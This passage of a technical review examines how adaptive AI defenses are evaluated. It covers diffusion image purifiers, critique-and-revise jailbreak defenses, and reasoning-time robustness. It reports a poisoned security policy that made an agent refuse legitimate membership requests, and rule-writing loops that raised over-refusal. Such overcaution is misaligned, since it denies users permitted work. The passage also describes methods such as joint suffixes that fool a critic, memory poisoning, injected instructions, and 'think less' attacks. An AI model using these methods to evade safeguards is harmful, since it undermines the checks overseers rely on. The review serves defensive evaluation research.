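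DiffPure was published in 2022, too late for the study to include. It adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, an image generator trained for that task. Differentiating through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so its designers had used a numerical method that avoids storing them. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed their attacks through a shorter run of the same process, which they could differentiate directly. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.38% to 46.84%, and that of GDMP, a related defense, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

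Lee and Kim also re-tested two of Croce and colleagues' nine defenses. They measured 33.48% for the noise-removing defense, almost the same as Croce and colleagues had found, and 49.28% for the settling layer, which is lower than the earlier result. They then proposed an improved purifier, but *Keep It Real* points out that they tested it only with the attack that had beaten the old one.

A random defense also lets an attacker resubmit the same image repeatedly. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that testing only one random cleaning understates this risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected several errors in earlier gradient calculations and cleaned each attacked image ten times. DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy if any wrong label among the ten counted as a failure, and 39.45% if the majority label decided. A further attack, which spreads smooth changes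 across neighbouring pixels, reduced accuracy to about 3% even with majority voting. That attack limits visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so it doesn't refute a claim made for the 8/255 limit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the defense's exact random draws in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). Most of the robustness disappeared, which suggests that it had come more from the noise hiding effective attacks than from purification removing them. Fresh random draws therefore protect such a defense only while the attacker can neither predict them nor retry often enough.

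Software defaults caused trouble again in newer defenses. Suppose a purifier repeatedly adjusts a single pixel $z$ to reduce a guiding loss $\ell$:

$$
z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\ell'(z_t), \qquad \frac{dz_{t+1}}{dz_t} = 1 - \eta\,\ell''(z_t).
$$

By default, common software treats $\ell'(z_t)$ as a constant, so it returns a derivative of 1. If $\eta\,\ell''$ is 1.5, the true derivative is −0.5, and the attacker moves the pixel the wrong way. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) corrected this fault in the tests of two versions of the purifier CLIPure, whose accuracy fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to zero. Kassis and colleagues found a similar fault in the tests of MimicDiffusion. Its accuracy dropped from 92.67% to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% when one failure among 128 cleanings was enough to count against the defense.

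Wesego and Rooshenas don't conclude that optimizing at test time is hopeless. Two versions of their purifier kept 71% and 87.5% accuracy on 128 images under an attack that computed gradients through the full optimization. However, they were testing their own defense, and the version that kept 71% had scored 88% against an attack that used less compute and only approximated the gradient.

Some designers still don't test against informed attackers. *FPT-Noise* (2025) and *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which defend a model that matches images with text, both assume an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Both papers state this assumption, but their results cover only that attacker. *ATAC* (2025), which defends the same model, includes tests against attackers with full access to its components.

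### From image defenses to text loops

Each iteration of these defenses corresponds to a round of revision. More rounds don't necessarily make a system safer, since *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a moderate length of purification helped robustness. The attack on Shi and colleagues' defense also suggests that when every final answer is a similar refusal, a tester may be able to use the intermediate drafts and critiques to see which prompts came closest to succeeding. This works as long as success is still judged by the final answer.

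In the detector-guided defense, a network that recognized altered images steered the corrections, and attacking it together with the classifier worked better than attacking the classifier alone. The critic plays the same role as that network and can also steer a revision in the wrong direction, so a tester has to check whether the loop ever turns a safe draft into a harmful answer.

Sampling makes the answers random, so a user who can regenerate an answer gets repeated chances, as does someone resubmitting an image. A designer could copy majority voting by running several critics and following the majority verdict, but this would take several times as much compute.

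Stored rules or memory correspond to outside data. The image-structure defense took its comparison images from the batch it was processing, so an attacker who controlled the batch could alter them too. Croce and colleagues also tried a version with separate, hidden comparison images, but it did no better than the static model, even against attacks that didn't account for the defense. A loop that consults past conversations is similarly exposed if attackers can write some of them. A fixed list of rules avoids this exposure, although an attacker may know what is on it.

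The two principles apply less directly to language-model defenses. A critique-and-revise loop edits the draft but leaves the attacker's prompt unchanged. The closest equivalent to adapting the model is a loop that rewrites its own standing instructions as it runs.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word slightly in the direction of a gradient, and the paper describes the available optimization methods as close to random search.

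Prompts also have no agreed counterpart to the 8/255 limit. Without one, testers can't compare text defense loops on equal terms, and they can't check an attack by removing the limit.

The last difference is that an image has one correct label, whereas people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Testers usually let another language model decide. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense whose filter resembles this judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A defense loop that uses the same model as the judge for its critic is an obvious example.

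Outside re-tests may be rarer for language models as well. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted this because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defenses later that year, which shows that outside re-tests are still possible.

### How to test such a defense

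Croce and colleagues recommend six steps:

- Attack the static model and run the resulting images through the defense, including those that nearly worked.
- Use several black-box attacks to check that the defended model really is more robust than the static one.
- Attack the full defense with strong white-box methods where possible.
- If gradients fail, try different stand-ins on the backward pass, including ones that use the intermediate steps.
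- Average over any randomness, or remove it by fixing the random seed.
- Always design an attack for the particular defense, and expect it to beat attacks that ignore the defense. In two of the nine original papers it didn't.

The advice on gradients has limited use for text, but a tester can follow the rest. Prompts that almost worked on the unprotected model belong in the test, because a defense loop can turn a near miss into a successful attack. Fixing the seed helps separate the critic's effect from random variation. For the image-structure defense, fixing the seed lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness had contributed about two points.

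*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) warns that if testers attack images the undefended model already misclassifies, a defense can push some of them into the right class, and these then count as restored. This can lift robust accuracy above the undefended model's accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues also ask designers to weigh any gain against the computation it needs, and suggest that the added computation could become an advantage if it increases the attacker's computation even more.

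## Critique-and-revise loops tested on fixed sets of attacks

Most published tests of critique-and-revise loops replay attacks that existed before the loop did. Four loops from 2024 and 2025 show the main designs. Gallego's 2024 loop rewrites every answer, using criticism from the drafting model, a separate critic, or a merger of the two. *Break the Breakout* (Kim, Yuk and Cho, 2024) rewrites only the answers that a scoring model flags as harmful, and repeats until one passes. MetaSC (Gallego, 2025) rewrites its answers and, after each conversation, its own safety rule. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refuses clearly harmful cases and rewrites only the uncertain ones. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) writes a new rule whenever an attack succeeds and applies it to later conversations.

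| Loop | Attacks | Judge | Models | Compared with | Did an attacker adapt to the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a critic (Gallego, 2024) | Harmful requests combined with jailbreak templates from internet forums | Llama-Guard-2 | Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | No defense | No |
| Repeated refinement (Kim and colleagues) | 619 prompts, some written by hand and some found by automated search | The scoring model used inside the loop | Zephyr-7B, Starling-7B | No defense, three other defenses | No |
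| MetaSC (Gallego, 2025) | 52 role-play attacks | Llama-Guard-3 | Six open models | Safety prompt, fixed loop | No |
| SafeBehavior (Zhao and colleagues) | Five attack methods, plus one that runs over several turns | Not named in the definition of success | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | No defense, seven other defenses | Only to its answers, in the multi-turn attack |
| Rule memory (Hu and Hooi) | Harmful requests in four kinds of disguise | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No defense, five other defenses | Yes, but the results tables omit that test |

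All five drew harmful requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection. Llama-Guard is Meta's family of models for classifying unsafe text. Most of the defended models are small open ones from 2023 and 2024, so the scores below are weak evidence about current systems.

### Criticism and rewriting can fail separately

In Gallego's tests on Mistral-7B, jailbreaks succeeded 91% of the time with no defense and 79% of the time when the model criticized and rewrote its own answers. Using Prometheus, a model trained to grade answers, as the critic lowered the rate to 54%. On the larger Mixtral, self-criticism cut the rate from 70% to 10%, and using Prometheus as the critic cut it to 4%.

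Running two models takes more memory, so Gallego also averaged their weights to make a single model:

$$
\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{critic}}.
$$

The loop cut the attack success rate from 88% to 21% on the merged Mistral and from 79% to 0% on the merged Mixtral. Both baselines are for the merged models without the loop, because merging changes the model under attack. Merging alone raised Mixtral's attack success rate by nine percentage points.

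A better critic doesn't help if the model doesn't use the critique when it rewrites. Kim and colleagues found that most of the failures they examined came from the rewriting step. Typically, the critique correctly identified the harm, but the input still contained the attacker's prompt, with its instruction for how to begin the answer, and the model followed that instruction again while rewriting.

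They responded by putting the prompt and the draft in JSON so that the model would treat them as material to edit. After one round, this reduced attack success from 5.3% to 1.8% on Zephyr and from 2.0% to 0.5% on Starling. The idea came from a jailbreak technique that disguises requests in a similar way. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the JSON wrapper and tried to write a prompt that still worked inside it.

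### Judges inside the loop

Without a defense, attacks succeeded 79.7% of the time on Zephyr and 74.1% on Starling, and the low rates that Kim and colleagues report suggest that a single round of refinement stopped nearly all of them. But those rates are also hard to interpret because they used the same scoring model to decide whether an answer needed rewriting and whether the attack had succeeded, an overlap that Rando and colleagues warn about. The loop continues until an answer passes or the rounds run out, so more rounds tend to lower the measured success rate whether or not the scorer is right.

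Suppose each version of an answer is harmful with probability $h$, independently of the others. The scorer passes a harmful version with probability $m$ and flags a harmless one with probability $f$. Among the answers it finally accepts, the harmful share is

$$
\frac{hm}{hm+(1-h)(1-f)}.
$$

With $h=0.5$ and $m=f=0.05$, 5% of accepted answers are harmful. The same scorer would give a success rate of zero once every answer had passed.

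The scoring model classified 95.6% of answers correctly on a separate test set. Kim and colleagues report attack success as low as 0.1% after ten rounds, far below the scoring model's 4.4% error rate. They also limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so the test couldn't detect harmful material that would have come later. The three rival defenses had no access to the scoring model, so the comparison favors the loop.

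A cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a stock refusal phrase, still gave a success rate of 54.6% on Starling after one round, against 2.0% from the scoring model. The 54.6% figure is surely too high, since a good rewrite can be harmless without refusing anything. An independent judge could have shown how much of the gap came from harmful answers that the scoring model missed. Hu and Hooi used different models to score answers in the loop and in the final test, though both models applied the same ten-point harm scale and cutoff.

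In SafeBehavior, the model first checks the request for harmful intent. If the request passes, the model drafts an answer and gives it a risk score. It returns answers that score below 0.3, refuses those above 0.7 and rewrites the rest. The scoring instruction allows only five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so the model rewrites only answers that score 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report that results hardly depend on the lower cutoff, with the upper one set to match. But every lower cutoff above 0.25 and up to 0.5 sorts the answers identically, so their finding isn't much evidence of robustness.

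Across the five single-turn attack methods, success rates ranged from 16% to 84% without a defense and from 0% to 8% with the full SafeBehavior system. Zhao and colleagues also tested the stages separately. On average, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the intent check alone, 3% against the risk score alone and 10% against rewriting alone. The intent check and risk score together stopped everything except 1% of attempts by Papillon, an automated method that keeps mutating its prompts. The full system, which adds rewriting, let through 5% of Papillon's attempts on Qwen and 8% on Mistral. Rewriting may save some borderline answers from refusal, but these results don't show that it added protection, so SafeBehavior's low attack success rates are mostly evidence for the intent check and risk score.

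Zhao and colleagues also ran Siege, in which an attacking model uses each answer to write a stronger prompt. Siege succeeded 14% of the time against SafeBehavior, the highest rate they report for the full system, and between 72% and 96% of the time against four other defenses. The attack adapts to the defended model's answers, but it was not designed around SafeBehavior's stages, and the results cover only three iterations.

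### Rules that change between conversations

In MetaSC, the critic compares each draft with a short written rule, called the specification. After each case, another model call, the meta-critic, proposes a replacement. In Gallego's notation, with "draft" for "response",

$$
\text{spec}_{t+1} \sim p_{MC}(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}_t, \text{draft}_t, \text{critique}_t, \text{revision}_t, \text{spec}_t).
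$$

The rule began as little more than the words "safety and harmless". With the largest model, one update turned it into a full sentence about protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal or unethical activities. Later updates mostly refined the wording.

The scores below give the share of final answers that Llama-Guard-3 judged safe.

| Model | Safety prompt | Fixed loop | MetaSC, rule frozen after 10 cases | MetaSC, rule always changing |
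|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3 405B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

MetaSC gained most over the fixed loop on Mistral-7B and the small Hermes model, which had the most room to improve. Part of that gain may come from outside help, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the new rules for all six models. Gallego used it because some of the weaker models couldn't follow the meta-critic's instructions. One case in 52 is worth about two points, so several of the smaller differences amount to one or two answers, and even a perfect score on 52 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of several percent. (Some scores, such as 0.95, don't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so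 they may be averages over several runs.)

Freezing the rule after ten cases worsened results by three points or less on five of the six models. Most of the gain seems to have come from the early improvement in wording. Gallego's comparison doesn't include a fixed loop given the final rule from the start, which would have tested this directly.

Hu and Hooi's loop adds a rule only when its internal detector flags an attack as successful. The rule describes the attack's disguise, such as nested role-play, rather than the topic of the request. In their published algorithm, the user who asked still receives the harmful answer, and the new rule protects only later conversations.

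Hu and Hooi started with an empty memory and ran each family of disguises as a separate stream. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.0% to 1.4% for the family that hides requests in code. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, it fell to nearly zero for all four families after the first 20 prompts. These results show that the loop can recognize a disguise it has just seen, but a long run of prompts in the same disguise is about the easiest test of that ability. They write that the loop also withstood an adaptive attack that combined several disguises to avoid triggering the rules, but they give no success rate or budget for it, so readers can't tell how strong the attack was.

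### What a user could do to the rule

Gallego didn't test whether a user could manipulate MetaSC's rule, so the following is an inference from its design. The meta-critic's input includes the user's prompt, and its new rule guides the next critique and revision. If a service kept one rule for all its users, any user could influence the defense applied to the next. A separate rule for each user would prevent this, but an attacker could still use a few conversations to shape their own rule before making the harmful request.

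The rule could become too strict or drift toward some other concern. The meta-critic has to keep the rule to one sentence, so new material can push out old. Its instructions also always describe the last critique and revision as "insufficient", even if the conversation was harmless and the answer was fine. Ordinary use might therefore tighten the rule without any attacker.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which studied a different defense called SED. SED watches a model that uses tools and writes a security policy after any episode it judges harmful. In a simulated Slack workspace, Noor and Jiang hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The model obeyed, and SED correctly judged the episode harmful. It then wrote a policy so broad that the model began refusing legitimate requests to add or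 invite people.

One such episode cut success on legitimate membership tasks from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. In a second batch of runs, the success rate was 52% instead of 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every poisoned run in both batches refused at least one legitimate request. SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 trials. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, including forged evidence and instructions meant to persist in the stored policy, and all five failed.

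The attack works only if the model follows the injection, and three newer models didn't. MetaSC has no equivalent barrier because it updates after every case, harmful or not. But its meta-critic is instructed to avoid the details of the example and look for general principles, which could make it harder to steer. The attack would have to be tested on MetaSC itself to find out whether it works there.

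Other experiments on stored text point to both kinds of damage. In *Membrane* (2026), poisoning a learning safety memory at a rate of 20% raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, but attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found a much larger loss of safety in personal assistants that remember past conversations. Attackers planted innocent-looking background, such as a job or a research project, and later made a harmful request that fitted it. Average attack success was 3.9% without memory and 18.2% to 24.6% with it. That memory wasn't part of a defense, but attackers could write to it through ordinary conversation alone.

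A designer could let MetaSC learn from ten trusted cases and then freeze the rule, which would close this route with little downside for most of the models Gallego tested. Noor and Jiang instead checked each new policy against harmless requests before saving it, which raised success on legitimate tasks from 52% to 88%. If the rule keeps changing, a tester should count the earlier conversations as part of the attack, because the same prompt may fail against one version of the rule and succeed against another.

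### What replayed attacks can show

Replaying the same prompts with and without a loop fairly tests whether the loop stops those prompts. It can also separate the contributions of the critic, the rewriting and the filters, as the tests above do. Weaker models don't always benefit most, because they have more to gain but are also worse at criticizing themselves. MetaSC helped the weakest models most, but in Gallego's 2024 test plain self-criticism helped Mixtral far more than the weaker Mistral-7B.

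Some designers of recent defenses acknowledge that replayed prompts don't adapt to the defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense that rewrites the user's prompt, distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defense from those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule. Because its experiments replay fixed attacks, the paper claims to have directly measured the defense only against the first group, and it doesn't claim that the defense is robust against the last.

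Testing a defense against an attack that searches for working prompts is better than using a fixed set, but the search has to suit the defense. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested a defense that updates itself with each incoming prompt against five methods that keep rewriting rejected prompts. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites answers to mislead the judge guiding such a search, and acknowledges that the defense would probably fail against prompts already perfected on another model. Replaying those prompts could therefore be a stronger attack on it than searching.

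Evaluations still commonly use lists of known attacks. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense that adjusts a model's internal signals. The tests included seven jailbreak methods and two over-refusal benchmarks. Even a long list leaves out prompts written to mislead a particular critic, which other researchers have tested directly.

### The cost of revising harmless text

MetaSC uses a fourth model call, beyond the usual three, to update its rule. Hu and Hooi measured 3.07 times as many calls as an undefended model makes, and 1.43 times the waiting time. SafeBehavior is quick when its first stage refuses a request, but slower when long prompts reach the later stages.

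Hu and Hooi's loop also refused more harmless requests as it learned. On a set of safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer, over-refusal rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after all four attack families, although they state in their abstract that it doesn't increase. Zhao and colleagues found no false positives on 150 borderline requests. Gallego's two papers include tests of general abilities and other safety tasks but not of over-refusal.

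Refusal rates don't capture answers that get worse without becoming refusals. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in academic writing in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked models to peer-review each paragraph, then revise it to address the review. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the original claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.3% and GPT-6 Astra 25.3%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. When asked only to polish the text, the models tested on this task retracted well under 1%.

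Some of those retractions may have been improvements. Two annotators compared the full papers with a separate set of rewrites that GPT-6 Astra made without the review step. They agreed that 18 changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. But both called 36 of 60 added caveats redundant. The retraction rates also depend on how a language model coded the rewrites, and other models agreed less about which claims had been removed.

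Liao and colleagues asked their critic for scholarly faults, and a safety critic might do less damage to harmless text. But Gallego's 2024 critic is also told to list what is wrong with an answer, and Kim and colleagues made their critic begin with words asserting that there was a problem. Madaan and colleagues found their critic too easily satisfied with answers to mathematics problems. Instructions to find fault avoid that, but they risk making the critic invent faults in good answers. Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues limit that risk by rewriting only answers that an earlier check has flagged. If an attacker gets a harmful draft past that check, the critic never reviews it.

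## Experiments that attack the critic or lengthen the reasoning

An attacker who knows that a critic will check the answer can look for one input that works on both the model and the critic. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, built a defense with a critic and then attacked it this way. Their defense blocks answers instead of rewriting them. One model, the generator, answers the request. A second model, the evaluator, acts as the critic and gets a short instruction to classify text as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the user gets a refusal. Neither model needs extra training, and the same model can fill both roles.

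### One input against two models

Brown and colleagues added the same suffix to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The suffix was a string of tokens optimized to work on all of them, and an automated search guided by a model's gradients took about four hours to find it. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, which can overstate success.

With no defense, a suffix trained against Vicuna-7B alone succeeded 95% of the time. When Vicuna also served as the critic, the rate fell to between 0% and 3%, depending on what the critic read. The suffix made Vicuna comply with harmful requests, but Vicuna could still classify them as harmful when prompted to.

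The critic may have flagged attacks partly because of how the suffix looks, a cue that an attack written in ordinary prose wouldn't provide. As the critic, Vicuna wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests, 91% when they ended in the meaningless string from which the search starts, and 100% when they ended in the trained suffix. The meaningless string did not have this effect on Llama-3 and GPT-4, but they flagged 100% and 68%, respectively, of the harmless requests that ended in the trained suffix.

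Brown and colleagues then trained suffixes to fool the critic as well, and tried several ways of combining the two aims. A critic that reads only the answer never receives the attacker's text directly, so for that design they got the generator to include text aimed at the critic in its answer. The table gives the highest success rate they report for each design.

| What the critic reads | Vicuna in both roles | Llama-2 in both roles | Vicuna as generator, GPT-4 as critic |
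|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 59% | 27% | no joint attack |
| Answer only | 67% | 21% | no joint attack |
| Request and answer | 49% | 44% | 10% |
| No critic, suffix aimed at the generator | 95% | 45% | 95% |

The answer-only critic was the strongest design for Llama-2 but the weakest for Vicuna, where it passed all 67 of the generator's harmful answers. Brown and colleagues had thought this design might be harder to attack, because the user's text doesn't reach the critic. Letting Vicuna's critic read the request too cut the success of the same attack from 67% to 21%, perhaps because the harmful request was now visible, but a suffix placed in the request itself still succeeded 49% of the time.

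The 44% for Llama-2 comes from an appendix in which Brown and colleagues tried three pairs of suffixes, which succeeded 44%, 35% and 20% of the time. A tester who had trained only the last pair would have reported less than half the best pair's success rate. The best pair did about as well against the defended model as the original suffix had done against the undefended one (45%). The critic still helped, since the best pair would have succeeded 66% of the time without it. That 66% also shows that the original 45% understated how vulnerable the undefended Llama-2 was.

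GPT-4 looks much better as a critic, with three versions of the joint attack succeeding 1%, 1% and 10% of the time. But the search for attack suffixes needs gradients, which nobody outside OpenAI can compute for GPT-4. In all three tests, the generator fails at the same rate as in the corresponding test with Vicuna as critic, which suggests that Brown and colleagues reused suffixes trained against Vicuna. If so, the 10% comes from a transferred attack, and an attack built for GPT-4 might do better. The paper describes an attacker who can only send queries, but the results for Vicuna and Llama-2 depend on access to the weights. It also states that these attacks are not the strongest possible and were not meant to be.

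### Why the two failure rates don't multiply

It is tempting to estimate the risk of a two-stage defense by multiplying the failure rates of the stages. If the generator fails on 10% of attacks and the critic misses 10% of harmful answers, the product is 1%. For a given attack $a$, the correct formula is

$$
J(a) = g(a)\cdot m(a \mid \text{harmful answer}),
$$

where $J(a)$ is the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user, $g(a)$ is the chance that the generator produces one, and the last term is the critic's miss rate on those harmful answers. The shortcut goes wrong if the tester measures the two rates under different attacks.

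For Vicuna with a critic that reads only the request, the suffix aimed at the generator made the generator fail 95% of the time, but the critic missed nothing, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of zero. Under the joint suffix, the generator failed 61% of the time and the critic missed 95% of the requests. The product of those rates is 58%, close to the measured 59%, so the two stages failed almost independently under that suffix. The estimate of zero was wrong because it used the critic's miss rate from an attack that didn't target the critic.

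The generator's and critic's failures were also linked in other tests. When Vicuna's critic read only the answer, it missed 67 of 100 cases, and the generator failed in 67. If these failures had been independent, the attack would have succeeded 45% of the time, but they occurred in the same cases, so it succeeded 67% of the time. The attack makes such a link likely because the text that fools the critic tends to appear only when the generator has followed the attack's instructions. GPT-4 missed ten cases in its worst test, and all ten were harmful answers, whereas independent failures would have given a success rate of 4%.

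Multiplying the generator's and critic's failure rates sometimes overestimates how many attacks get through. In one test of Llama-2 with a critic that read both texts, the generator failed in 48 cases and the critic missed 56, which gives a product of 27%. Only 6% got through, because the generator had already refused in 50 of the cases the critic missed.

There is a bound that holds without any assumption about independence:

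$$
\max_a J(a) \le \min\Big(\max_a g(a),\ \max_a m(a)\Big).
$$

Here $m(a)$ is the chance that the critic passes a case, regardless of what the generator did. If the strongest attack on each stage alone succeeds 10% of the time, the strongest joint attack could succeed at any rate up to 10%, not necessarily near the 1% found by multiplying the two rates. Even this upper bound requires knowing the true worst-case success rate for at least one stage, and testers have only lower bounds on those rates.

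Using a different model as the critic may make its failures more independent of the generator's. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support for this in ordinary use, concluding that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator. Against an attacker, however, separate weights are only part of what matters. In Brown and colleagues' first test, a single model filled both roles, and the two roles failed on different inputs until someone searched for an input that broke both.

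Developers make a similar argument about deployed safeguards. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic describes one layer that inspects incoming data and another that checks outgoing actions, and concludes that the two "fail independently". Reading different text makes it harder to fool both layers with one input, and no attack in 129 browser scenarios got past the pair on Opus 5. But reading different text from the generator didn't protect Vicuna's answer-only critic.

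How much a second layer adds can also depend on the model it protects. In Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, probes that inspect incoming data cut one attack program's success rate on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. On Sonnet 5, they cut it only from 19% to 16%, whereas the same proportional reduction would have brought it to about 4%.

### Loops that rewrite

The largest gap in the evidence on critique-and-revise defenses is that no one appears to have published results for an attack optimized against the whole loop. Hu and Hooi mention an adaptive attack on their rule-writing loop but give no success rate, and the multi-turn attack on SafeBehavior adapted only to the defense's answers.

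Brown and colleagues' numbers don't fill it, because rewriting can fail in more ways than blocking can. The chance of a harmful final answer is a sum of three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{harmful revision}) ={}& P(\text{harmful draft, critic misses it, harmful revision})\\
&+ P(\text{harmful draft, critic finds it, harmful revision})\\
&+ P(\text{harmless draft, harmful revision}).
\end{aligned}
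$$

A defense that blocks is exposed only to the first part. The second part accounts for most of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined. An attacker could target whichever part is easiest to increase, and wouldn't need to fool the critic to increase the last two.

However, the attacker's influence has to persist through several randomly sampled texts before it reaches the revision. Brown and colleagues found it "finicky" to get even one string copied into an answer, and a rewriting step would often remove such a string. A rewriting loop might therefore be harder or easier to attack than a blocking one, and a tester would have to run the joint attack to find out.

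### More reasoning before the answer

A model can also use extra computation to reason before it answers. Reasoning models write intermediate text in which they can analyze a request, detect an attempted trick and revise their planned response, so a single call can partly replace separate drafting and critique steps. Developers usually let users or programmers choose how much reasoning to request.

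In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested at OpenAI whether more inference-time compute protects a model against attacks. They varied only the amount of reasoning in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had no training against the attacks used and, in the text experiments, no special warning about them.

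Much of their evidence comes from artificial tasks with one right answer. In the simplest, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked span, which the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the span with a long list of examples in which the attack had succeeded. Another used a separate model that had up to 25 attempts and received a description of each failure.

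For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned longer. In some settings it rose first, because a model needs some reasoning to multiply the answer by seven. When Zaremba and colleagues planted instructions in web pages, the success rate fell in a similar way and reached zero in most settings. They also ran 35 known jailbreaks on each of 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the responses, which became safer almost steadily with more reasoning.

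Harmful requests that an attacker could rephrase freely were an exception. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The rewritten request often dropped the harmful purpose and asked for information with ordinary uses, so an answer might have been within OpenAI's policy even though the judge counted it as a success. That is plausible, and it means some of these successes weren't failures of the model. But critique-and-revise loops mostly deal with requests of this kind and apply rules as loose as "safety and harmless", so this exception is more relevant to someone designing such a loop than the arithmetic results are.

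Longer reasoning also gave limited protection against the strongest white-box attack, in which an attacker with access to the weights optimizes the numerical inputs that represent tokens, including inputs that match no actual word. When these inputs were unrestricted, the attack's success rate quickly approached 100%. Longer reasoning helped the defense when their size was capped, but the attack still succeeded if it used enough of them. Ordinary users can't send such inputs, so the result is closer to a stress test than to a realistic attack.

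Other attacks changed how much the model reasoned. In a "think less" attack, the attacker persuades the model to reason briefly, which removes the protection that longer reasoning provides. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could catch it by flagging unusually short reasoning.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on cases with a typical amount. In some of those cases, the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest that attackers could cause such loops on purpose, which they call "nerd sniping". More reasoning helped on average but not in every case, so a tester who reports only the average can miss an attack that exploits the exceptions.

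The most realistic test used forty human attackers, who didn't know which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to 4%. More reasoning slowed the attackers, but they still found all 20 working prompts requested at every level. Prompts found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% of the time at each of the top three, so increasing reasoning beyond the third level did little against replayed attacks.

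### Reasoning that the attacker can read

OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, asked what happens if an attacker can see the reasoning. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set the length of the reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

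The models behaved much as OpenAI's had when judged only by their final answers. As the reasoning limit rose, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored increased from about 35% to about 75%, and the share of tests in which it protected a secret in its prompt increased from about 60% to about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The prompts in the injection and secret-keeping tests spelled out what the model should do, so it had a definite rule to apply when it reasoned for longer.

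Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60 percentage points. The models' robustness on harmful requests fell by between 20 and 40 points.

They explain this with a short probability argument. Let $E_L$ be the event that at least one forbidden token appears among the first $L$ tokens of the reasoning. Any text with a forbidden token among its first $L$ also has one among its first $L+1$, so the probability of $E_L$ can't fall as the text gets longer. If each token carries a risk of at least $p$, whatever came before it, then

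$$
P(E_L) \ge 1-(1-p)^L.
$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. Real models may not have a constant minimum risk, and a model that has firmly committed to refusing may have almost none from then on. The first half of the argument is more likely to hold, but it nearly follows from how the failures are counted.

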